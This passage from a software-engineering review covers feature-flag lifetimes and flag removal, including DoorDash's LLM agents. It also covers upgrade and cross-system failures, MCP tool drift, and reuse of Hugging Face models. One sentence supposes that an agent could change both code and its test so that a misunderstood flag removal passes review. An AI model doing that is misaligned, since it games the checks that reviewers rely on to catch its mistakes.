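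### How long flags stay in the code

*Feature toggles* (Rahman, Querel and colleagues, 2016) examined Google's Chrome browser between 2010 and 2015. Two later papers summarise the results, but one gives the number of releases as 39 and the other as 35. According to *On the Removal of Feature Toggles* (Hoyos, Abdalkareem and colleagues, 2021), the use of flags grew steadily except during a campaign to remove them. Release flags are meant to be short-lived, but 53% stayed for more than ten releases, which at Chrome's pace in those years was well over a year.

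Hoyos and colleagues studied 12 open-source Python projects. Developers removed 75% of flag components within 49 weeks. A component is one part of a flag's code, such as its definition or a branch that checks it, so the figure does not exactly measure how long whole flags last.

Tërnava (2026) gives the most detailed history in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, based on the version records of Kubernetes and GitLab up to August 2025.

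| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Years of flag history | 8.6 | 5.1 |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Flags still in the code | 155 | 403 |
| Median time in the code | 734 days | 185 days |
| Longest time before removal | 2,305 days | 1,696 days |
| Current flags older than that | 8 | 25 |

The median includes flags that developers had not yet removed. An average over only the removed flags would be too low, because it leaves out the ones that nobody deletes. Tërnava used a survival estimate, a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It counts a flag that is still in the code after 900 days as having lasted at least 900 days. For Kubernetes, the removed flags had lasted 472 days on average, far less than the median.

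Some of the Kubernetes additions and removals were only edits to existing flag definitions. Developers changed the format of 65 definitions in 2019, reordered the list in 2022 and moved another 34 definitions in 2025. Each time, the version history recorded old lines as deleted and new ones as added, which Tërnava's method counts as removals and additions. These edits account for about 211 of each. If the totals include them, developers actually added about 392 flags and removed 237, so they removed about 60% of the flags they added instead of 74%. Tërnava proposes a scale on which anything below 70% is "critical", and the correction would move Kubernetes into that range. It would not change the number of flags still in the code.

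An old flag is not necessarily stale. Kubernetes takes each feature through experimental and trial stages before declaring it ready for general use, and it releases about a quarter as often as GitLab, which releases monthly. The median flag lasts about six releases in both projects, so a two-year-old Kubernetes flag may still guard a feature whose readiness is undecided. The 33 flags that have outlasted every removed flag are more suspicious, but one of them guards a feature that has officially been experimental since 2019, so the project may never have decided whether that feature is ready.

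*Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports 1,659 stale flags out of more than 56,000, or about 3%, at DoorDash, a US food delivery company. The company treats a flag as stale if code still refers to it, nobody has modified it for 90 days or marked it as retired, and it is not on a list of exceptions. The 3% depends on this definition and can't be compared with the 53% for Chrome, which measures how long release flags stayed. DoorDash's engineers add about 2,300 flags a month.

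### What developers say about cleaning up

In Hoyos and colleagues' survey of 61 practitioners, most said they removed flags when a feature became stable, during regular audits or while restructuring code. About 5% kept kill switches for long periods or did not remove flags at all.

Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues, who wrote *Software Development with Feature Toggles*, identified 17 practices in articles, talks and research papers, then asked people at 45 companies which they followed. All 20 who replied used a dedicated system for creating and managing flags. Far fewer had a routine for removing them:

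- Fourteen gave flags an expiry date, nine of them by adding a removal task to the team's list.
- Ten limited the number of flags.
- Nine tracked unused flags.
- Four prepared the deletion at the same time as they added the flag.

These numbers probably overstate how common the practices are, because a practice counted if the respondent followed it about half the time. Most of the companies had also published something about their use of flags, so they may have paid more attention to flags than other companies do. Removal tasks are easy to postpone. One practitioner said they stayed at the top of the list for the next round of work for about six months.

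According to InfoQ (2020), Uber's engineers gave three reasons for their backlog of stale flags. Records did not clearly show which flags were stale, the people responsible for them changed, and developers had no incentive to clean up.

### Removing a flag step by step

Several companies now automate much of this work. The tank program's old fine-measurement mode, for example, records tenths of a millimetre, and the company has permanently switched it off.

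1. The tool finds a settled flag. Google's system, for example, lists flags whose value has not changed for a long time.
2. It replaces the flag with its final value. For the fine-measurement mode, this is "false":

```
if False:
    store(reading_in_tenths)
else:
    store(reading_in_millimetres)
```

3. It simplifies the branch. The condition can never be true, so only one line remains:

```
store(reading_in_millimetres)
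```

4. It deletes whatever existed only for the lost branch, such as the function that calculated tenths of a millimetre and the tests for it.
5. It sends the change to an engineer, who accepts, corrects or rejects it.

The second step matters most. If the tool wrongly took the final value to be "true", it would keep the other line, and the display would permanently show about 34 centimetres for a full tank. The code alone is not a reliable source for the value, because its default may differ from the setting in the live service. If a team adds a feature with the default "off" and then turns it on for everyone, a tool that reads only the code would delete a feature that all the customers are using.

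According to *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025), tests cause most of the trouble in the fourth step. The tool should delete tests that cover only the removed branch, but some tests check several flags at once, and even people find it hard to decide what those tests should become.

### What the removal tools have achieved

Uber's *Introducing Piranha* (2020) presents a tool that carries out steps two to four with fixed rules. Piranha searches the program's syntax tree, a representation of its grammatical structure, for the patterns that code usually follows to check a flag. It has generated deletions for 1,381 stale flags at Uber. Fixed rules work less well when the connection between a flag and its branch is hidden, as at DoorDash, where the flag's name, its lookup function and the branch that depends on it are in three different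 files.

Google's Sensenmann system removes unused code of any kind (Norman, 2023). It logs each run of the company's internal programs and proposes deleting those that nobody has run for a long time, along with any libraries that only those programs need. It submits more than 1,000 deletions a week and has removed nearly 5% of all C++ code at Google. Norman writes that engineers accept a growing share of the proposals but does not give the figure.

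Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes SCARF, a system that combines analysis of the code with records of what runs. SCARF deleted over 100 million lines in five years, according to Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023). This total shows that automatic deletion works on a large scale, but not how often a tool proposes to delete something that people still need.

A log of program runs also doesn't show a dormant branch inside a program that runs every day. Knight's order router was in constant use, so all its code, including Power Peg, would have counted as alive by this measure. Finding such a branch requires information about the flag or about which lines run.

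In the last two years, companies have tried using language models to remove flags, since a model can follow a flag through files where fixed rules cannot. Nikolov and colleagues say that Google's Gemini handled the main code well but do not report how many of its flag removals reviewers accepted. Chandratre and Datar found that accounts from five other firms, including Duolingo and Atlassian, also omit this figure.

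DoorDash's own results are more complete. One agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, looks up the flag's live setting and proposes a final value. An engineer confirms the value. Another agent then edits the code, runs the tests and submits the change for review. Chandratre and Datar examined the 50 most recent removals:

| Difficulty | Flags | Accepted unchanged | Accepted after revision | Failed |
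|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 18 | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Complex | 26 | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 31 | 14 | 5 |

A removal took about 14 minutes on average and cost $4.79 in model fees, compared with an estimated one to two hours of an engineer's time. In the five failures, the agent deleted most of the unused code but missed one or two links in a long chain of function calls, and an engineer had to finish the removal.

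Chandratre and Datar conclude that the agents' weakness is incomplete work rather than incorrect work, because they observed no bugs from any of the 50 changes. Their figures make this less certain. In one passage they attribute eight of the 14 revisions to unused code the agent had left behind, but their breakdown by difficulty attributes six of those eight to incorrect changes to tests. Incorrect test changes are more serious than a leftover variable, since the tests are supposed to catch the agent's other mistakes. If an agent misunderstands a flag and changes both the code and its test to match, the test will pass, much as Mars Climate Orbiter's ground software passed its acceptance test.

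Fifty changes are also a small sample. Even 50 trials without a failure would show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 6%, by the arithmetic used earlier for safe records. The company evaluated its own system, on code in only one language. Still, reviewers accepted nine in ten of the removals with at most minor corrections, and no other company with a language-model system has published comparable figures.

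### Whether to delete old flags or leave them

Stale flags mostly create a small, constant burden. Developers have to read past them and keep their tests working. When a company moves to a new version of a library, engineers may spend time updating code that never runs. Uber adds that an error in the flag system might make old code run again. Many stale flags control very little code. Rahman found in *Feature Toggle Usage Patterns* that dead flags in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, cover four lines on average. Those lines can call a much larger function, so the count doesn't limit the possible damage.

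Deleting unused code still means changing a working program. Norman found that many engineers resisted automatic deletion, and complaints outnumbered thanks. His team reassured them that version control keeps deleted code, so anyone can restore it. This makes a bad deletion easier to correct than an accidental reactivation, because the deletion usually causes problems soon, while people still remember making it, whereas Power Peg was reactivated after nine years of disuse.

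If the person who added a flag has left, nobody may be able to confirm its final value or say whether it is a kill switch, which makes it harder to remove. Keeping the flag is also risky, because nobody will understand the code if it starts running by accident, and waiting makes this worse. The best time to plan a flag's removal is therefore when the team adds it. Kubernetes does something similar. One of its flag definitions carries a note that the feature became generally available in version 1.33 and that developers should remove the flag in 1.36. Until then, the definition locks the flag to its default, so the old branch is still there but no setting can start it. Locking seems a good first step for any flag without an owner, because if something still depends on the other branch, unlocking the flag is easier than restoring deleted code. Teams should keep kill switches, however, and test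 them regularly, since even a familiar one can fail in a new case, as Cloudflare's did.

Whether deletion is worth the effort depends on how often stale flags cause harm, and none of these studies measures that. Suppose that removing a flag costs $50, including the reviewer's time, and that an accidental reactivation would cost $100,000. Removal pays for itself if the chance of reactivation over the flag's remaining life is greater than 1 in 2,000. But the removal itself could also break something, and a company would need about 6,000 removals without a failure to show that the chance of this is below 1 in 2,000. That is far more than DoorDash's 50. Google submits that many deletions in about six weeks, so its records of restored code, if published, could be used to estimate the chance fairly precisely for unused code in general.

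There is even less evidence on reactivation. Chandratre and Datar, Hoyos and colleagues, and *Software Development with Feature Toggles* all illustrate the danger with the same accident, at Knight Capital in 2012. *How the adoption of feature toggles correlates with branch merges and defects* (2020) comes closer to measuring harm, comparing 949 open-source projects before and after they adopted flags. But it covers flag use in general and can't separate stale flags from those that still serve a purpose.

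Researchers could use existing records to make a first estimate of how often settled flags change unexpectedly. Tërnava has published the dates on which Kubernetes and GitLab added and removed their flags, and both projects discuss bugs in public. Researchers could count the bug reports in which a settled flag changed unexpectedly and divide by the total years that settled flags had stayed in the code. The estimate would miss faults that nobody reported, and it would be of little use for private companies such as Knight, where a single reactivated branch can cost far more.

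## Studies of upgrade failures and mixed software versions

A feature flag keeps two versions of one feature inside a program. During an upgrade, two versions of the whole program often run at the same time on different machines, and each reads data that the other wrote. Researchers have studied the resulting failures mainly through bug trackers, where open-source projects publicly record faults and repairs.

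### Why each version has to read the other's data

In a full-stop upgrade, engineers shut down every machine, install the new version and start everything again. Users cannot reach the service during this time, so operators of large services prefer rolling upgrades. If a service runs on 100 machines and each takes five minutes to restart, upgrading them one by one takes more than eight hours, but the other 99 keep working during each restart. Until the upgrade finishes, machines running the old and new versions exchange messages and use the same stored data.

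A new version is backward compatible if it can read what the old version wrote, and an old version is forward compatible if it can read what the new version writes. A rolling upgrade needs both, as does any upgrade that engineers may want to undo. Otherwise, a full-stop upgrade needs only backward compatibility. Apache Ignite's *IEP-132 Rolling Upgrade*, a design proposal for a distributed database, accordingly sets requirements for old servers as well as new ones.

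Forward compatibility is harder to achieve, because the programmers of the old version have to prepare for data whose format nobody has designed yet.

### A value that the old version cannot read

Suppose the water company runs its tank program on three servers, A, B and C, which share a database. The program records the pump's state as a number, 0 for off and 1 for on. The company then buys a pump that can also run at half speed, so version 2 of the program uses the number 2 for that state. Version 1 reads the state like this:

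```
if state == 0: show("off")
elif state == 1: show("on")
else: stop_with_error("unknown state")
```

Version 2 adds one line for the value 2. It reads every old record correctly, so it is backward compatible. Version 1 is not forward compatible, because it stops when it reads a 2.

| Stage | On version 1 | On version 2 | Latest record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | A, B, C | none | 1 | All servers work |
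| One server upgraded | B, C | A | 2, written by A | B and C stop |
| Upgrade finished | none | A, B, C | 2 | All servers work |
| After a rollback | A, B, C | none | 2, written before the rollback | All servers stop |

The errors on B and C disappear when the upgrade finishes, so the engineers may never look for their cause. A week later they find an unrelated fault in version 2 and reinstall version 1 on every server. The value 2 is still in the database, and no server can now read the record, which makes the rollback worse than the upgrade. Each server stops when it tries, and stops again after every restart.

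If the programmer had made version 1 treat any unknown value as "on", B and C would have kept running but shown a pump at half speed as fully on. An old program that interprets a new message as a familiar one, as the eighth server at Knight Capital did, can do more damage than one that stops.

### What 123 upgrade failures had in common

*Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) analyses 123 failures from the issue trackers of eight open-source systems that store or process data across many machines. The database Cassandra and Hadoop's file system, HDFS, account for 82 of the failures. The researchers left out bugs that would also appear in a fresh installation of the new version. At least two people classified each failure independently.

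Upgrade failures were more serious than other bugs. Developers gave the highest priority to 38% of upgrade failures, compared with 10% of other bugs. These figures leave out Cassandra, whose bug tracker uses a different scale but shows a similar gap. Two-thirds of the upgrade failures affected all or most users, and 28% brought down the whole cluster, the group of machines that runs the system. An earlier study found that 24% of failures in general affected all or most users, though it covered a partly different set of systems. Of the 112 upgrade failures with usable version information, 70 were discovered only after the new version's release.

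Upgrade failures are rare overall, making up 7 of the 198 randomly sampled failures in that earlier study. They seem to be more common among large outages, since a review of 597 public outage reports found that 16% involved a hardware or software upgrade.

Of the 123 failures, 77 (about 63%) arose because one version could not read the other's data or misinterpreted it. Stored data caused 60% of these and network messages 40%. In 50 of them, the two versions used different data layouts. For example, a new version of Mesos, which shares machines among programs, required an ID in every saved state file, but the old version had not written one, so every worker machine stopped. In the other 27, the program could read the data but misinterpreted it. An older client of Kafka, which passes streams of messages between programs, sent a newer server a field with its default value. The two versions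 treated that default differently, and the server failed.

Developers had foreseen many of these differences. In 24 of the 77 cases, they had written code to read the other version's format, but the code was faulty. In another 17, they had written no such code.

A third of the 123 failures came from the upgrade procedure itself. For example, HDFS programs waited 30 seconds for a machine that announced a restart, which was long enough for an ordinary restart but not for an upgrade. They then marked the machine as permanently bad and wrote new data to fewer machines than they should have, so that data could be lost. Settings and software libraries that no longer worked with the new version caused the remaining 5% of failures.

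*Why do Upgrades Fail and What Can We Do About It?* (Dumitraş, 2009) cites an earlier finding that most upgrade failures came from people violating procedure, for example by omitting steps. This does not necessarily conflict with the bug-tracker result, because bug trackers record faults that developers can repair. An operator who forgets to upgrade a server has little reason to report it there.

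### How little it takes to reproduce them

Testing an upgrade requires two versions of the software, and in theory testers would have to try every possible pair. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the failures took very little to reproduce:

- One machine was enough for 57% of the failures, and only one failure needed three.
- Nearly 90% happened every time, without any special timing.
- Half appeared under default settings with the operations in the systems' own stress tests.
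- All but 14 could appear in an upgrade between consecutive major or minor versions.

The last result greatly reduces the testing needed. A project with 20 releases has 190 pairs of an older and a newer version, but only 19 pairs of consecutive releases.

These results probably make upgrade failures look easier to reproduce than they are. The researchers included only bugs that developers had resolved, and faults that appear only on thousands of machines are harder to diagnose and repair. A test on three machines would not have shown the database overload that prolonged Google's outage in June 2025. The trackers also omit unreported failures that operators cleared by restarting everything or going back to the old version.

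Upgrade tests were not enough to prevent failures. Four of the eight projects had some, but the share of failures that reached released software was no lower in those four. In Cassandra, one of the four, the share was close to 80%. A Kafka developer discovered that the project's upgrade test had accidentally skipped several versions.

### Tools that search for upgrade failures

Zhang and colleagues built two tools from these findings. One of them, DUPTester, runs a small cluster on a single computer, using the projects' existing tests as its workload. It tries three procedures: a full-stop upgrade, a rolling upgrade, and adding new-version machines to an old cluster. It found 20 unknown failures in four systems, of which 14 crashed the upgraded machine. Developers had confirmed seven by publication.

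The researchers also ran DUPTester on 15 randomly chosen failures from their own collection, and it reproduced five. By their analysis, existing tests contain what is needed to trigger more than 70% of upgrade failures, but a suitable test can still be hard to run automatically during an upgrade. Some of the tests were written for parts inside the program, and the tool could translate them only partly. The sample is also too small for a precise estimate, and the true share of failures the tool can reproduce could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

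DUPChecker compares the written definitions of message and file formats in two versions, without running either, and reports changes that break compatibility, such as a new field that every message must contain. It found 878 incompatibilities in seven systems and classed 700 as errors and 178 as warnings. These are not counts of failures, because an error causes a failure only if one version writes that kind of data and the other reads it.

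The number that developers confirmed is unclear. The paper's introduction gives a figure close to 300, but the paper later reports that the developers of HBase and Impala confirmed everything they received, which would be 468 by its counts. Similar checkers already existed, and the researchers were surprised that these projects had not been using them.

Reviewers of the study's data and code gave it a "Results Reproduced" badge, according to SysArtifacts' *Artifact Review Summary*. That is good evidence that the calculations are right, but rerunning an analysis does not test whether the researchers classified each failure correctly.

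*UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that generates its own tests. Random testing works badly for upgrades because each upgrade takes tens of seconds or minutes, whereas a database can carry out hundreds of thousands of ordinary operations a second. UpFuzz therefore runs each generated test on the old version first, and upgrades only if the test seems worth the time. It favours tests that produce unusual stored data of a type whose definition changed between the versions.

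A known Cassandra bug shows why this helps. After a user creates a table and deletes its last column, a request for one row returns one row in version 2.2 but two after an upgrade to 3.0. The fault appears only if the row also ends exactly where a block of stored data ends. A test that meets both conditions runs the same lines of code as many harmless tests, so a tool that looks only for new lines of code would not favor it.

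UpFuzz found 15 unknown faults of this kind in recent stable versions of Cassandra, HBase and HDFS. Users typically report one or two such faults a year in each system. Six of the 15 crashed the cluster and four lost or corrupted data. The systems' developers confirmed eight. DUPTester found only two of the 15, both of which occur in any upgrade regardless of workload. UpFuzz found seven of the 15 only when it used its analysis of stored data. UpFuzz's developers made the comparison, and two of them had also worked on DUPTester.

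UpFuzz tests only full-stop upgrades, so it cannot find incompatible network messages, which appear only when both versions run at once. These messages caused 40% of the version mismatches in the 2021 study. *Towards Correct Dependency Orders in Erlang Upgrades* (Ferenczi and Tóth, 2025) is narrower. It presents checkers for programs in Erlang, a language that lets engineers replace parts of a running program, that find upgrade instructions that would replace the parts in the wrong order.

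### Failures between systems that are each correct

Mismatches like those between versions of one program also arise between different programs maintained by different teams, even when no upgrade is under way. Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, call these cross-system interaction failures. By their definition, each system meets its own specification, and the fault lies in a difference between the two.

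The study attributed 11 of 55 publicly reported incidents at Google, Microsoft and Amazon to such failures. These lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes. In one, a monitor that Google had taken out of use reported the resource usage of Google's user-identification system as 0. A quota system took the 0 as the expected load and cut the user-identification system's resources, causing an outage that reached YouTube and Gmail. The count of 11 is partly a matter of judgement, because the reports gave few technical details and only four of them mentioned changes to the code involved.

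For more detail, the researchers searched the issue trackers of seven open-source systems that companies often run together. They sampled 360 reports that named at least two of the systems and found 120 interaction failures.

| Where the systems disagreed | Cases | Typical mismatch | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 61 | Names, table layouts or special values that mean different things to each system | HDFS gave compressed files a size of −1, and Spark, a data-processing system, rejected negative sizes |
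| Configuration | 30 | One system ignores or overwrites a setting meant for another, or the setting means something else there | Spark ignored login settings that it needed to connect to Hive, a database system |
| Monitoring | 9 | Wrong status reports, or automatic actions based on them | Spark reported success for jobs that had failed |
| Control | 20 | Wrong expectations about when and how another system will respond | Flink, a data-processing system, kept repeating a request that another system was still carrying out, until thousands had piled up |

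Spark's check on file sizes was a precondition, the kind of written assumption that Jézéquel and Meyer recommended. Here the precondition itself made the jobs fail, because it was wrong about HDFS. The repair changed one number:

```
before:  require(length >= 0)
after:   require(length >= -1)
```

This fixed Spark, but any other program that read file sizes from HDFS still had the same problem. Of the 115 cases with a code repair, 46 were fixed this way, by adding a check or handling an error without changing how the systems worked together. In all but one case, the project whose software made the request did the repair. Its developers had more reason to act, and changing the other system might have broken other programs that relied on the old behaviour.

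Tang and colleagues call Mars Climate Orbiter a classic example, but it does not fit their definition because its ground software violated the interface specification. The HDFS case is a better example because Spark's developers had not been told that a file could have a negative size.

Few projects test these connections. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests, which run several components together, involved the other systems it depended on. The researchers wrote a simple test that stored 422 values through Spark or Hive and read them back through various interfaces. They found 15 discrepancies, including numbers that could not be read back at all. By the time of publication, developers had acknowledged nine but confirmed only two as bugs, and they pointed out that users could avoid many of the others by changing a setting. One of the two products had more than 350 settings for its query language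 alone, so most users would not find the right one.

The failures in the trackers are probably a biased sample here too. Three-quarters of the 120 failures led to crashes or similar breakdowns, but users are more likely to notice and report a crash than a slightly wrong result. The researchers also left out reports that developers had rated as minor. They note that operators' mistakes, such as planning too little capacity, are unlikely to be reported to the developers. Like Zhang and colleagues' study, this one gives no failure rate.

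### Defences

A program can put a version number in every message and file so that the software reading them knows which format to expect. Zhang and colleagues found several ways this can fail. Kafka's developers once changed a format without changing its version number. In Cassandra, machines learned each other's version only when they opened a connection, so a message that arrived early could pass a check it should have failed.

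HDFS treated a saved file as compressed if its version number was above 24. Its developers then raised the number in an old release from 19 to 31, although that release did not compress its files. A later release read 31, tried to decompress the file and failed. The developers proposed linking each number to a list of features, so that the software would check the list for compression instead of assuming that a higher number supports every earlier feature.

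**Add-only changes.** An add-only rule lets developers add optional fields to a format, but not remove, renumber or reuse existing fields or make new ones compulsory. HDFS identified storage types by their position in a list, so when developers inserted a new type in the middle, every later type moved up by one and machines still running the old software read the wrong type. Adding new entries at the end avoids this.

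An add-only change can still make an older version of a program fail. In the water company's program, the change is add-only because the new value 2 comes after 0 and 1, but version 1 still stops. The add-only rule protects data that a program already understands. How an old program handles something new depends on how its programmers wrote it.

**Two-step upgrades.** The company could first release a version 1.5 that can read the value 2 but never writes it. Once all three servers run 1.5, the company installs version 2. Servers on 1.5 and 2 can then work side by side, and a rollback from 2 to 1.5 is safe, although a rollback to version 1 still is not.

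Some products build the two steps into one release. GridGain's *Rolling Upgrade*, the documentation for a commercial database, describes how operators restart machines on the new version one at a time and then switch the whole cluster to it with a single command. Until the switch, the cluster rejects changes to the structure of its tables, presumably so that nobody creates something the old version cannot read. Developers who need a new column therefore have to wait.

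Synadia's *NATS Server Version Mismatch* documents a check for NATS, a messaging system, that flags any server whose version differs from the majority. The check would have found one forgotten server among eight. Mixed versions are normal during a rolling upgrade, so operators also need to know when the upgrade should have ended. Synadia gives the finding "info" severity, which makes it easy to overlook.

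**Tested rollback.** A rollback test installs the old version, upgrades it, writes data with the new version and then reinstalls the old one. The test has to use the new features. If the pump never runs at half speed while version 2 is installed, the water company's test will miss a rollback failure that will occur in service.

DUPTester found that Cassandra 4.0 would not start on an older kind of table. Before it stopped, it had already written log entries that version 3.11.4 could not read, so 3.11.4 crashed when an operator went back to it. One protection is to check, before the new version writes anything, that it can handle all the stored data.

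Emergencies leave little time to check an upgrade for compatibility. In February 2012, a leap-day bug took down Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Zhang and colleagues, the upgrade that engineers installed to end the outage was incompatible with a network component and caused a second outage, which lasted three hours.

### Tools used by AI agents

AI agents call outside tools, such as a calendar or a database, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server describes each tool and the inputs it accepts, and the agent's language model uses that description to write its requests. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that 32.5% of the tools in the servers it tracked had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% had been dropped. Over twelve weeks, the share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. *Same Name, Different Server*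 (2026) reports that the registry where developers look up servers does not version the tool definitions, so an application has no standard way to learn that one has changed.

These figures measure change, not failure. An ordinary program breaks when a tool's input is renamed, but a language model may adapt by reading the new description. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) describes research on recurring faults in MCP servers as limited.

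Compatible updates can also cause trouble. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examines updates that keep every old request valid but widen what an agent can do, for instance by adding a delete option to a tool that could only read files. Its pilot compared 228 pairs of successive releases and found the changes it focuses on in 20 of them, all from six servers. That is too few to estimate how common such updates are. A checker like DUPChecker would miss them because it looks only for changes that stop one version from reading the other's data.

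## Repository studies of how AI models are reused

Developers who build on an openly published AI model usually start at a model hub, a website where people share checkpoints. The largest, Hugging Face, hosted over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). Two years later, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues counted 1,922,385 for *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). Only 148,729 of these, about 8%, had received at least one "like" from a user.

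Each repository keeps a history of its changes. It normally holds a checkpoint, a configuration file that describes the model's structure, and a model card, which is a document about the model's uses, performance and risks. After loading a checkpoint, a developer can fine-tune it or change it in other ways:

- An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that the developer trains while the original ones stay fixed.
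- Quantization stores the parameters with fewer binary digits, so that the model needs less memory.
- Merging combines the parameters of two or more models.
- Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

The developer can then publish the result as a new model and name its parent in a few lines of metadata. For the hospital that fine-tunes a model on discharge letters, they might look like this:

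```
base_model: example-lab/general-model
license: apache-2.0
language: en
datasets: example-hospital/discharge-letters
```

Other developers can build on the hospital's model in turn, so families of models form.

### The shape of model families

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps these families in a snapshot of 1.86 million models. One family, with 147 members in five generations, descends from IBM's language model Granite 3.1. IBM's model has 18 children, of which 13 are quantized copies and five are fine-tuned models. Only two of the fine-tuned models have descendants.

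Some chains run to nearly 40 generations, but these are rare. The snapshot contains 191,072 fine-tuning links, 40,922 chains of two links and 10,965 chains of three. Each fine-tuned model in this count has one parent, so about 21% have a recorded grandparent and 6% a recorded great-grandparent. The real chains are probably longer, because Laufer and colleagues could follow only links that developers had recorded.

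A derived model had a different licence from its parent in 15% of 320,065 pairs, and the new licence was usually less restrictive. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models forbids some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement. When the licence changed among Gemma's descendants, the new one was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such conditions. A company that relies on the new licence may unknowingly break the original terms.

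Even permissive licences require people to pass on the licence text and copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues checked the files of 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Among applications that used models with complete notices, only 5.75% kept them. Missing notices are more a legal problem than a technical one, but they give an unusually clear measure of how poorly developers pass on information, since a notice is either in the files or not.

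Documentation also gets thinner, with a child's model card on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derived models have cards containing words such as "automatically generated". Readers can't always rely on the parent's card to fill the gaps, because Laufer and colleagues found that the declared task, such as translation or classification, differed in 23% of parent-child pairs. In those cases, the parent's description of its intended use doesn't fit the child.

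### How engineers choose a model

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) published the first study of these choices, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face*. They interviewed 12 users of the hub and analysed 63,182 model repositories from August 2022. Three years later, the hub was about 30 times as large.

The engineers followed similar steps. They decided whether an existing model could do the job, picked candidates, fine-tuned and tested them on their own task, and deployed one. They often had to choose again after testing. Ten of the 12 complained of missing details, and nine had found that a model's accuracy or speed differed from what its publisher claimed. Some could not reproduce the results even when they followed the published steps with the same data and hardware.

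Most of them took a model's popularity as a sign that others trusted it. Popularity is weak evidence of good documentation. The ninth most downloaded model at the time, a version of SpanBERT with 6.9 million downloads a month, had no model card. Jiang and colleagues judged the documentation missing or inadequate for 80% of models.

A newer survey suggests that the gap between claimed and actual performance persists. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports responses from 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in applications. Asked for their three main worries about reuse, 42% of the users chose performance that does not match claims, more than any other risk. Popularity seems to matter less than it did in the interviews, since only 14% of users rated download counts as critical, but it may influence people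 more than they admit in a questionnaire.

Only 22% of the publishers said they fully documented more than four-fifths of their models, and nearly two-thirds said that time pressure often or always got in the way. Ajibode and colleagues also found that publishers and users expect the same facts in different places. For example, 65% of publishers put test results in the README file, while the largest group of users, 38%, look in the model card. This disagreement may be mostly about terminology, because on Hugging Face the README file serves as the model card. Training settings are a more convincing example, since most publishers describe them in the README and many users expect them in a separate configuration file.

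About 7% of invited publishers and 5% of invited users took part. People who care about documentation were probably more likely to answer, so actual habits may be worse than those reported.

### Bugs in the act of reuse

Pan, Biswas and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Bugs Found while Reusing Pre-trained Natural Language Processing Models*, studied the problems that arise once developers start work. They searched the issue trackers of 11 popular language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and identified 984 bugs by hand. They reported a total of 9,214 issues, but the correct total is 6,000 in ten repositories, because two of the models share a repository and the researchers counted its 3,214 issues twice.

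The largest group of bugs, 32.3%, came from updating the model, which includes moving it to another system, retraining it and loading saved checkpoints. Another 21.4% came from wrong settings for language, such as the maximum length of a text or the way the software splits it into tokens. In several of the reported cases, the model met a kind of text that its makers had not prepared it for:

| Reused model | New use | Result |
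|---|---|---|
| A multilingual version of BART | Translating Spanish into English | Short sentences came out in Arabic |
| BERT | Text in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi | The software lost vowel symbols |
| Multilingual BERT | Chinese text | The software put spaces around characters, which can change the meaning |
| T5 | Retraining on a developer's own English data | Outputs began with German or Spanish text |

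The BART case resembles a reused program failing outside its tested range, although it involved no overflow. The model translated long sentences correctly, so a developer who tested only those would have seen no problem.

Of the 984 bugs, 68.3% crashed the program, 16.0% produced wrong behaviour and 8.1% caused poor performance. Faults that don't crash the program are probably more common than these figures suggest because, as with failures between systems, people are more likely to report a crash. Repairing a crash can also introduce such a fault. Developers usually fixed memory failures by training on fewer examples at a time. Pan and colleagues warn that very small batches can make a model less robust, though they did not test this.

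These models are several years old. The largest had 11 billion parameters, and the loading software has changed since. Later studies rely more on developers' reports than on bug counts. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of Hugging Face's forums that found 17 kinds of difficulty with reuse. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, publishers who built on other models mostly had trouble with incompatible software and hardware, while application developers more often had trouble with missing documentation and disappointing results. That difference fits the earlier bug counts, since incompatibilities, unlike disappointing results, tend to cause crashes.

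### Facts that a careful developer would need

**Training data.** *When Models Meet Users* cites a study of 159,000 models in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets. Jewitt and colleagues studied models that people had liked, along with those models' ancestors, and could link 26% (39,942 of 152,246) to a named dataset. That figure includes models whose only listed dataset belonged to an ancestor. If the training data is undisclosed, the hospital cannot tell whether the general model was trained on medical abbreviations or on the hospital's own test letters.

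The hub's metadata can record a model's task and language, but this can leave the model's intended inputs unclear. "English" covers both newspaper articles and a doctor's hurried notes, and a model may handle one much better than the other.

**Known faults.** In the study of 159,000 models, only 18% came with any information about bias. Publishers may also know of faults that they cannot afford to repair. One engineer told Jiang and colleagues about a large language model whose training had gone wrong in places, but which was too large to retrain. In such cases, a warning in the model card is the only cheap remedy.

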